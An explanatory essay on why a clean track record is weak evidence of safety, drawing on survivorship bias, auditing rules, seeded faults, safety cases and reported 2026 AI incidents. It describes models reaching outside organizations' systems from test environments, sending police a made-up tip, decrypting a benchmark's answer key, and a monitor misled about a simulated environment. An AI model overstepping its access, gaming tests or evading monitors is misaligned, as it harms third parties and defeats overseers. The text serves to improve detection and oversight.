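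In one of Wald's examples, 400 planes take off and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Suppose that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q, and that no plane crashes without being hit. The 32 planes with one hit are then the survivors of a larger group of about 32/q planes, the 20 with two hits are the survivors of about 20/q², and so on. These groups must add up to the 80 planes that didn't come back unharmed:

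32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q = 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. To compare parts of the plane, an analyst also needs to know what share of all hits land on each part. Suppose that 27% of all hits land on the engines, but only 20% of the hits on returning planes do. By Bayes' rule, the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 0.20/0.27, or about 0.63, well below the average of 0.85 for all hits.

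Wald could do this because he knew that 400 planes had taken off, so he knew that 20 were missing. When nobody catches a billing error, there is no similar count to show that it is missing from the records.

### The projects that ended

Denrell applied the same idea to business in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by observing other organizations, but those that failed have often disappeared, and people talk more about successes. A risky practice that harms performance can therefore seem to improve it.

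Suppose 50 companies let their agents act freely. Thirty save $100,000 each, and the other 20 lose $500,000 each and end the project. Another 50 companies use a cautious design and save $40,000 each. The risky design loses an average of $140,000 per company, but a consultant who surveys only the projects still running will find that it saves two and a half times as much as the cautious one, even if every answer is accurate.

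Missing failures bias a comparison when the practice being studied affects which projects disappear. This is likely when the practice is meant to guard against large losses. If companies mostly ended their projects because of budget cuts, and did so equally often with and without the practice, the surviving projects would still be a fair sample.

### From a failure to a record

Outsiders can use a failure to judge an agent design only after it has gone through several steps, and it can be lost at any of them.

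| Step | How a billing error can drop out |
|---|---|
| It happens | The agent hasn't had any bulk price changes yet, so it hasn't had the chance to get one wrong |
| Someone notices it | A customer whose bill is $3 too low doesn't call |
| Someone reports it | An employee corrects the bill and doesn't mention it |
| Someone publishes it | The company refunds the customer and keeps the matter private |
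| Someone links it to its exposure | A news story describes the error but not how many tasks the agent had done |

Suppose billing agents across an industry make 1,000 serious errors a year. If people notice 40% of them, report half of those, and publish 5% of the reports, the public will learn of 10. If companies then get better at checking and notice 80%, the public will learn of 20. The agents would look twice as dangerous, even though they make the same number of errors.

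The steps also change the mix of recorded errors. Suppose an agent overcharges 100 customers and undercharges 100, and that 60 of the overcharged customers complain but only five of the undercharged do. A team that designs its controls from the complaints will concentrate on overcharging, even though undercharging is just as common. Dividing total complaints by an average detection rate wouldn't correct the mix, because the rate differs between the two kinds of error.

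### Public databases and success stories

Several organizations collect reports of AI failures in public databases. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, relies heavily on news reports. So does the incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. News reports tend to cover harm that somebody could see and connect to an AI system. A customer can easily report a chatbot's insult, but a person whom a model wrongly rejects for a loan may never learn that a model was involved.

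Unusual events can attract attention even when they harm no one. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a model that worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. According to the entry, this didn't directly harm anyone but was a credible sign of risk. The event was unusual enough to make the news, whereas thousands of routine failures that did real harm may not have made it.

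An entry like this is good evidence that something can happen, and one well-documented case is enough to help a team decide what to test for. It is poor evidence of how often the thing happens, because the summary doesn't give the number of test runs. Crash records for most driverless-car companies have the same gap.

Better reporting only partly solves this. NASA runs a confidential system in which American pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes and near misses, including many that would never have reached the news. But reporting is voluntary, so NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. A similar system for AI agents would help people notice and report failures, but someone would still have to count the tasks agents attempt to work out how often they fail.

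Companies' success stories are biased in the opposite direction. Suppliers' websites feature customers who still use the product and were happy to be quoted, and rarely those who abandoned it after a month. Reading both kinds of source doesn't cancel out the biases, because nobody knows how strong either one is. Someone who finds 50 failures in a database and 50 successes on suppliers' websites still can't tell whether the failure rate is closer to 50% or to one in a million.

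### Searching old logs

In 2026, AI companies searched their own models' logs, which provided unusually direct evidence of failures that had gone unnoticed. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. This prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which models attack simulated targets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained access to a real organization's systems. Four of the runs affected the same organization.

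The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence had been in its logs for up to three months. The two organizations it first reached hadn't noticed anything either. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, the incidents would have gone unrecorded.

The failures took so long to find partly because nobody was reading most of the logs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. A small sample will probably miss rare events. If a company checks a random 1% of its runs, it has only about a 6% chance of including any of six bad ones.

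Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in the environments where it trains models. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer.

The July search was intended to find exactly this kind of event, but it missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to look through the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the incident in those runs in August, about seven months after it happened, while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic disclosed it in September.

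Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a model reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Catching all four incidents is reassuring, but less so than the number of transcripts suggests. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about one time in twenty. The search's designers also knew what the four looked like, so it may work less well on other kinds of incidents.

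### The false police tip

A less serious failure was discovered even later. On July 18, during an automated test that involved visiting randomly selected websites, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

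The tip did little damage because the police department flagged it as spam, and it never reached the center that checks tips. But flagging it also made the failure less likely to come to light, because a detective who received the tip might have asked who sent it. A company that relies on outsiders to report its agent's mistakes will hear least about the ones outsiders handle easily, so it can have many near misses without learning of any.

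Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such events into four categories and describes those found so far as having minimal real-world impact. This is consistent with the result of the wide search in September, which was for incidents as serious as the first four. The number of failures a company finds depends partly on what it looks for. The October report also omits the names of the organizations involved, at their request and to protect their systems. That is a good reason to withhold details, but the omission makes the events harder for outsiders to check or count.

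### What 10,000 quiet runs would have shown

The July review makes it possible to estimate how easily an attentive observer could have missed the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who had watched 10,000 runs, picked at random, would have seen none of the six with a probability of

(1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 0.65

So there was about a 65% chance of watching 10,000 runs and honestly reporting that no model had reached a real organization's systems.

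This is only an illustration, because the runs were not independent. Four of the six were repeats of the same evaluation. An observer who watched complete evaluations instead of scattered runs would have had only three incidents to find, and a roughly 80% chance of missing them all. The environments in all three incidents came from the same outside partner and had the same kind of configuration mistake, so an observer who watched only other partners' evaluations could have watched any number of runs without seeing an incident.

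The choice of denominator matters even more. Including the fourth incident, seven runs were involved. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, which makes the problem look almost 3,000 times rarer than six in 141,006. Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use, because the larger total includes many transcripts in which a model had no opportunity to reach the internet, and the smaller one comes from hacking exercises run without the usual safeguards.

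The office of US Rep. Casar raised the same issue in a letter of September 2. It complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week later.

Even a complete record contains only one outcome for each run. In one of the three original incidents, the model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about its newer models. When Anthropic later restarted the model from various points in the same run, the model usually carried on. By September, Anthropic thought the good ending might have been luck.

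### What OpenAI found

The number of known incidents at OpenAI also grew as people looked for them. By August 1, the company had widened its investigation and found signs of further cases (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026, *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment*). On September 16, it disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it disclosed four more, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

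Searching on this scale is expensive. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* that the search covered 50 petabytes of data and cost $500,000 a day, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized agent activity by early October. Cross writes for a minor news site, so these figures are less certain than the disclosures. If they are accurate, they help explain why companies seldom search their old logs without a particular reason.

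Only a handful of incidents have been published. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes by late September. Most of these may turn out to be harmless, but a gap this large leaves a lot of room for judgment about what counts as an incident.

This makes it risky to compare companies by their incident lists. Anthropic and OpenAI have long lists partly because they searched for incidents, and a company that never looks at its logs can truthfully report that it knows of none. A customer who picks the supplier with the shortest list may be picking the one with the worst detection. A long list isn't a sign of safety either. To compare two suppliers, the customer would need to know how many runs each one searched, how it searched them and what share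 of known failures its method catches.

### When the logs were off

The incidents so far left traces that someone could find later. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a case in which the usual warnings could not have appeared. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

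A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged exchange went to anyone for review. No warning could have appeared whether or not anyone misused the models, so the likelihood ratio was exactly 1 and the lack of warnings was not evidence either way. Someone who saw no warnings in those eleven months might still have concluded that the contractors were behaving well. If the filters had been running and able to catch all misuse, the lack of warnings in 133 million exchanges would have put the upper bound on the frequency of misuse at about one in 44 million.

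The absence of warnings could have revealed something about the filters, though. Contractors and staff were trying to get harmful answers as part of their work, and a working system would very probably have flagged some of those attempts. Someone who expected regular warnings could have become suspicious when none arrived.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could partly replace the missing evidence. It had a model read every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from testing exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the 378 chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information that could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes.

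This is much better evidence than the lack of reports, and it makes widespread, obvious misuse unlikely. It is less conclusive about rare or disguised misuse. Staff would miss any concerning exchange the model failed to flag. By the rule of three, finding no concerning transcripts in a sample of 30 means that up to about a tenth of the 378 test transcripts could still be concerning.

Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist without its knowledge. Its previous risk report, from February, came out while the gap was still open and didn't cover these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since changed its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It made this change after learning that part of its earlier confidence rested on a record that couldn't have contained bad news, although nothing bad had come to light in the meantime.

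Anthropic learned of a second problem on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had been using models for purposes outside their assigned work, and the access they used had stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A company that measures only its response time would count this as a success, because that figure leaves out the weeks before the tip.

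Readers of a company's risk report have to guess what it leaves out. Anthropic asked one of its models to review the draft against internal documents. The model objected that the company had removed an incident that was, in the model's view, among the most informative about the models' behavior. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, still took the report as moderately good news, assuming that Anthropic hadn't left out the worst incidents. Thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as those disclosed and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. This reasoning is sensible, because someone who already assumes that many failures go unrecorded should be less alarmed by a disclosure than someone who took a clean record at face value.

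### Estimating the failures that nobody recorded

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check how many have marks. If half the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. The same method can also estimate the number of errors.

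Suppose one reviewer at the billing company reads all 2,000 traces and finds 12 errors of any size. A second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first one's list, finds ten, and six errors are on both lists. The first reviewer caught six of the second reviewer's ten, which suggests a detection rate of about 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, there are about 20. In general,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found, m is the number on both lists, and N is the estimated total. The reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so about four remain undiscovered. With such small numbers the estimate is rough, and the total could reasonably be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

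The formula assumes that both reviewers looked at the same traces and that someone can tell when two entries describe the same error. It also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an error on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is usually the weakest assumption, because some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose there are really 40 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle. Each reviewer finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, the result would be:

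| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by the first reviewer | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by the second reviewer | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |

The estimate is 18 × 18/13, or about 25. The reviewers have found 23 different errors and would conclude that they had missed two, when they had actually missed 17. Their lists overlap so much because both contain mainly the obvious errors. If instead one reviewer concentrates on credits and the other on addresses, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

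Two AI reviewers may be especially likely to find the same errors. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and it missed one of the three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A second monitor that relied on the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake. The billing team would do better to combine methods that depend on different information. For example, one person could read the traces while another compares customers' payments with their contracts.

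The formula can mislead when the lists aren't independent, as in Anthropic's own searches. The first search found three incidents, and the wide one found those three and the fourth. The formula gives 3 × 4/3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents are missing. But Anthropic designed the wide search after it knew about all four, so it was bound to look for incidents like them. Reports from the affected organizations would have made a much more independent second list. That list was empty because the organizations Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, and the formula can't produce an estimate without any reports.

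With three or more lists, statisticians can measure some of the dependence between them and correct for it. More lists will not help with an error that none of the methods can detect. If the billing software saves the wrong amount but reports the right one to the agent, every trace will look correct, and an estimate based on traces will miss the error however many people read the traces.

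## Testing a control directly

Financial auditors often have to judge controls that leave little evidence when they work. If a company requires a second signature on large payments and its accounts show no improper payments, the requirement may have prevented some, or nobody may have attempted any. American auditing rules don't allow auditors to judge the control from the accounts alone.

### Design and operation

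Those rules are in *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Auditors must assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of each control they test. A control's design is effective if it would prevent or catch the errors it is meant for when competent people with enough authority operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if people with that competence and authority do operate it as prescribed.

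Suppose the billing company switches to design B, in which a person approves risky changes. The approval step is badly designed if the reviewer's screen shows a customer's new credit but not the invoice behind it, because even a careful reviewer can't tell that $9,000 should have been $90. It is also badly designed if only changes above $500 need approval, since a wrong price that costs each of 10,000 customers $40 would take effect without review. A well-designed step can still fail in operation. The reviewer may approve everything on a busy afternoon, or may be too junior to refuse. Anthropic's bioweapon filters failed in operation, however good their design was, because a setting had switched them off on some platforms for eleven months.

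An auditor who finds no errors in a company's transactions can't conclude that the controls work. Under the standard, effectiveness "cannot be inferred from the absence of misstatements", and the auditor must test the control itself. The auditor should still consider the clean accounts when deciding how much testing the control needs. This agrees fairly well with the Bayes' rule calculation, in which six quiet weeks raised the chance that design A is sound from 50% to 59%. An increase that small justifies testing a little less, but it is a poor reason to skip testing.

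The PCAOB also has auditors rate a weakness by the errors it could let through, whether or not one has occurred, so a missing approval step is equally serious before and after the first loss. But if the auditor finds a large error that the controls would have missed, that is a sign of a serious weakness. Under the standard, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. The same is true in the billing example, where a single failure would have cut the chance that design A is sound to 6%. Auditors don't expect any control to work every time, however, so one failure isn't enough to conclude that a control is ineffective.

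Auditors rank their tests by how much evidence each usually gives. For the approval step, from weakest to strongest, they would be:

| Test | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the reviewers whether they check every change |
| Observation | Sits with them for an afternoon |
| Inspection | Reads the log to see who approved each change and how long they took |
| Re-performance | Checks a sample of changes against the invoices and compares the results with the reviewers' decisions |

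Inquiry alone is never enough to test a control. Re-performance can also miss a control that isn't working when errors are rare. If the auditor rechecks 100 approvals and all 100 changes were correct, the reviewers made the right decision every time, but someone who approved everything without looking would have too.

Test results also go out of date. Auditors can rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they confirm that the program hasn't changed and that the company manages software changes well. Even then they must eventually test it again, because the data can change while the program stays the same. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that works only if every amount in a file is positive, and so fails when credits begin to appear as negative amounts. A spending limit written for charges could fail on the billing agent's credits in the same way. This exception doesn't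 cover human reviewers, and it probably doesn't cover a language model that reviews changes, since the model's supplier may update it.

### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error that someone plants to see whether a control catches it. It makes it possible to test the approval step without waiting for the agent to make a mistake. Anthropic's coding study was a test of this kind, and only 143 of 1,053 testers refused a dangerous command.

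The billing company could prepare 300 bad changes that can't take effect even if someone approves them, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work over several months. If the reviewers stop all 300, their miss rate for faults of that kind is below about 1% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

Getting the same evidence from natural errors would take far longer. If changes bad enough to cause a loss come up once in 5,000 tasks, the company needs 1.5 million tasks to see 300 of them.

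| Bad changes, all stopped | Upper bound on the miss rate | Tasks needed if the company waits for natural ones | Time at 50,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 150,000 | 3 years |
| 100 | 3% | 500,000 | 10 years |
| 300 | 1% | 1.5 million | 30 years |

The table also shows why an approval step's clean record is weak evidence. A control's exposure is the number of times it was needed. If one change in 5,000 is bad, the reviewers would receive an average of 0.4 bad changes over six weeks and 2,000 tasks, with a two-in-three chance of receiving none.

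A measured miss rate helps with the original decision about approvals. If reviewers are as inattentive as the testers in the coding study, a flawed agent's failures would have to cost about $184,000 each to justify requiring approvals. If the company's own reviewers stop 240 of 300 planted changes, the threshold falls to about $31,000. If they stop only half, it is $50,000, and improving the reviewers' screen may help the company more than debating whether it needs reviewers.

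The same method measures the detection rate of a log review. Suppose the team plants 50 errors in copies of its traces, and a reader finds 40 of them along with 12 real ones. The reader's detection rate is about 80%, so there are probably about 15 real errors. Companies can sometimes use a few real cases they already know about instead. For example, Anthropic's wide search found the four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) again. If Anthropic had instead planted 100 varied cases and the search had found them all, the company could have put the miss rate for that kind of case below about 3%.

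Engineers use a related technique, fault injection, to test how a system behaves when one of its parts breaks. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shut down the company's servers at random during working hours so that engineers would build services that survived the loss. The billing team could take the approval service offline in a test copy of the system and see whether the agent's changes wait or go through unapproved. This test may need only a few runs, because ordinary software usually does the same thing each time and a single unapproved change would reveal the flaw.

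### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The figure of 1% applies only to faults like the planted ones. Suppose the team planted 300 misplaced decimal points, but in half of its real mistakes the agent credits the correct amount to the wrong customer because two customers have the same name. If reviewers miss 60% of those, they miss about 30% of real mistakes, and the test would not have shown this. Planting a few faults of each kind doesn't solve the problem. If only ten of the 300 planted changes involve the wrong customer and reviewers stop all ten, they could still miss up to 26% of mistakes of that kind.

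Software researchers have compared artificial faults with real ones. In mutation testing, a program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and engineers count how many of the changes their tests catch. In 2014, René Just and colleagues studied 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. Tests that caught more of the artificial faults also tended to catch more of the real ones. For about 73% of the real bugs, tests that exposed the bug also caught additional artificial faults. These results are encouraging, but about a quarter of the real bugs had no such link, and the share may differ when the control being tested is a person approving an agent's work.

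Planting many faults can also change how people work. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the billing team put 300 bad changes into 2,000 tasks, its reviewers would see one every few minutes and would probably be more alert than usual. Spreading them over 50,000 tasks would give a more realistic result, though that is still far more bad changes than a good agent would produce.

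Airports have used the effect by projecting images of weapons onto real X-rays of luggage, which tests screeners and keeps them in practice. If the billing company continues to plant faults, the reviewers' extra alertness becomes part of the control, and the measured miss rate remains valid. The miss rate will probably rise if the company stops after one test.

The best source of realistic faults is the agent. The team can collect errors from its traces, near misses and runs on test data, and plant copies. It helps if someone other than the approval step's designer chooses the errors, since the designer will tend to think of the ones the step was built to stop. But seeding can test only for kinds of error that someone has seen or imagined. Real operation can produce others, which is the best reason to keep consulting the track record too.

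### Failure criteria fixed in advance

A team that decides what counts as a failure after seeing the results can usually find a reason to excuse bad ones. Suppose the billing team decides before launch to check every trace and to stop the agent if the traces show a set number of serious errors in 2,000 tasks, whether or not the errors caused harm. As before, a flawed design makes a serious error once in 500 tasks and a sound one once in 10,000.

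| Rule | Chance of stopping a flawed design | Chance of stopping a sound design |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first serious error | 98% | 18% |
| Stop at the second | 91% | 2% |
| Stop at the third | 76% | 0.1% |

Stopping at the second error looks like a good rule. Suppose the team finds two wrong credits, both to closed accounts, and decides to count only errors that lose money. If one serious error in ten leads to a loss, the revised rule would stop a flawed design only about 6% of the time. Each excuse for not counting an error may sound reasonable on its own, as NASA's did when it accepted damage to the shuttle's seals.

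A fixed criterion can turn out to be wrong, as with the airline benchmark in which half the tasks had faults, so it would be foolish to refuse ever to change one. When a team does change a criterion, it can record the reason and apply the new rule only to later tasks. It could also ask someone who hasn't seen the results whether the change makes sense.

AI companies have begun to set thresholds of this kind for their models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned AI systems that speed up research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high. A threshold also needs a measurement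 that still works when the system gets near it. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning its models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version a small share of the work and increases the share only if nothing goes wrong. The billing agent does 50,000 tasks a year, or roughly 1,000 a week. If a new version handles 5% of them in its first week and fails at one task in 20 on average, there is a 92% chance that it fails at least one of its 50 tasks. The company would have two or three failures on average, instead of the 50 expected if the new version did all the work that week.

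This protects well against common failures but hardly at all against rare ones. A version that fails once in 5,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of failing during that week, so passing the first stage is weak evidence that the version is safe. The first stage also has to include difficult tasks and last long enough for people to notice mistakes. Customers who see their bills once a month, for example, may not notice a billing mistake within a week.

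Sometimes the team can also split a dangerous task into stages. A wrong price applied to every customer on a plan might cost $2 million. If the agent first changes the price for 1% of those customers and someone checks their next bills, the same mistake costs about $20,000.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. A bug in the program that checked such updates had let this one through. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike listed earlier successful deployments of the same type among its reasons for having trusted the update. Those successes were evidence about other updates, but they couldn't show whether the checking program would stop a bad one. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages.

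### Reviewing successes

Most organizations investigate when something goes wrong, so they seldom review a lucky pass. In a study published in 2005, Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi tested whether reviewing successes as well as failures helped Israeli soldiers learn to navigate. Soldiers who discussed both after each exercise improved more than those who discussed only their mistakes. The groups came from separate companies, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, the result makes sense, because people who discuss a success have to ask whether they found the right hill by reading the map or by following someone else.

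The billing team can do the same by choosing traces at random, whatever their outcome. If 5% of successful runs are lucky passes, a random sample of 60 successful runs will contain at least one about 95% of the time. The PCAOB also says auditors should vary which tests they perform, and when, so that nobody can predict them, and that precaution would be useful here.

### Precursors in nuclear power

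Serious accidents at nuclear plants are so rare that regulators can't learn much by counting them. Instead, they study precursors, events that could have become accidents if more had gone wrong. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stuck open and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, the operators recognized the leak after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was at 97% power, and part of the core melted.

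In 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a program to analyze precursors to core damage. For each event, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core be damaged. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Nothing had leaked through the hole, but the commission estimated that this and other faults at the plant had added about six in 1,000 to the chance of core damage.

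The billing team can use the same calculation with much simpler models. Suppose it finds three errors in its traces, none of which cost anything:

| Error | What prevented the loss | Chance that the same error would cause a loss next time |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 credit instead of $90 | The account happened to be closed, as 1% of accounts are | 99% |
| Wrong price for 40 customers | A nightly check that catches 80% of such errors | 20% |
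| The same refund entered twice | The billing software, which misses 1% of duplicates | 1% |

The loss report shows zero losses, but adding the chances in the last column gives 1.2, which is a better estimate of how many losses errors like these would normally cause. The table also distinguishes a near miss that a control stopped from one that was harmless by luck. The team has a reason to trust the billing software a little more because it stopped the duplicate refund, but no control stopped the credit to a closed account, so that near miss isn't a reason to trust any of them more.

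The method depends on someone noticing the event and the chances in the last column being roughly right. The team could get the figure for the nightly check by seeding. Analysts of a nuclear plant have to rely on a large model, and their total will miss any way of failing that the model leaves out.

### Safety cases

A team may have seeded-fault results, rollout records and precursor figures and still not know whether the system is safe. A safety case combines this evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

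Suppose the billing agent makes 50 bulk price changes a year, and that a wrong one costs $2 million if it reaches every customer. The company claims that its controls reduce the expected loss to about $100 a year:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets 1% of bulk changes wrong | Ten errors in 1,000 test changes | Real changes are harder than the test ones |
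| Reviewers miss at most 1% of the wrong ones | They stopped all 300 planted faults | Planted faults are easier to spot |
| A mistake that gets through costs about $20,000 | Each change goes to 1% of customers first, and someone checks their bills | Staff skip this stage when they are in a hurry |

The expected loss is 50 × 0.01 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $100. Without the reviewers and the staging, it would be $1 million. If the reviewers actually miss 30% of the agent's mistakes, the expected loss is $3,000, so the conclusion holds even if one claim is badly wrong. It is more sensitive to several claims failing together. A confusing invoice that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer, in which case multiplying the two rates understates the risk. The team's clean record doesn't appear in the table, and anyone adding it would have to state which claim it supports.

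Some safety cases have failed badly. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that about 40% of the hazards in the safety case had been left open and about 30% unclassified. He mainly blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed from that record.

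Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in a 2011 paper that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. Leveson wanted engineers to assume instead that a system is unsafe and search for ways it could cause harm. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

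Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, though he proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them much shorter. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study software safety, have proposed a version in which the team must look for reasons to doubt each claim ("defeaters") and record how it dealt with them. The last column of the billing table is a small example. Defenders of safety cases can also reply that confirmation bias affects any kind of assessment, and that a written argument at least gives critics a particular step to attack.

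This last reply is persuasive only if such a critic exists. A company that wants its agent approved has little reason to look hard for defeaters, and an outside critic can't find many without access to the logs and tests. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and was still accepted with its flaws. Leveson's question about effectiveness also remains largely unanswered, because it is hard to measure how many accidents a safety case has prevented. A safety case seems worth writing for the questions people have to answer in writing it, but its existence is weak evidence that the answers are right.

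### Proven in use

Some engineers do accept a track record as evidence of safety, under strict rules. IEC 61508, the safety standard for electronic systems, lets a manufacturer use a component because it is "proven in use". This is the strongest institutional version of the view that a good record should count, and it requires much more than a period without complaints:

- The component has a clearly limited function, and the record concerns one specific configuration of it.
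- Past conditions of use were the same as the future ones or close enough. If they differ, the manufacturer has to show by analysis and testing that the difference doesn't matter.
- Documents show how much use the component has had, and there was an effective way to detect and record its failures.
- The record is long enough to show that dangerous failures are as rare as the intended use requires.

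The standard has four safety levels. For a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, each level has a limit on how often the function may fail when called on. An annex gives the amount of failure-free use that would demonstrate each limit, and the numbers follow the rule of three:

| Safety level | Must fail less often than | Failure-free uses needed for 95% confidence |
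|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The billing company's 2,000 clean tasks would not qualify its approval step for level 2, because a use counts only when the step had to stop a bad change, and the reviewers would have faced about 0.4 of those on average. Even level 1 would take about 150,000 tasks. The agent as a whole fits the rules even less well, because its function is broad and its model may change several times a year. A spending limit fits them fairly well because its function is simple, its code seldom changes, and the billing software may have run it for years at hundreds of other companies.

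The first Ariane 5 launch shows why the rule about conditions of use matters. In June 1996, the rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds after launch because of guidance software taken from Ariane 4, where it had worked without trouble. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster, so a number in the program became too large for the space reserved for it. Engineers had left that number unprotected because on Ariane 4 it could never get so big. The software's record on Ariane 4 was accurate and included no lucky escapes, but it didn't apply to a different rocket.

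When the conditions are met, a record can be better evidence than a test. It covers combinations of events that no tester thought of, and the people involved were doing their real jobs. It can also reduce the testing that a new product needs, and conservative Bayesian inference gives a way to calculate by how much. A company that ignored ten years of well-documented use and relied on one week of planted faults would make the opposite mistake to the billing team's.

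### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

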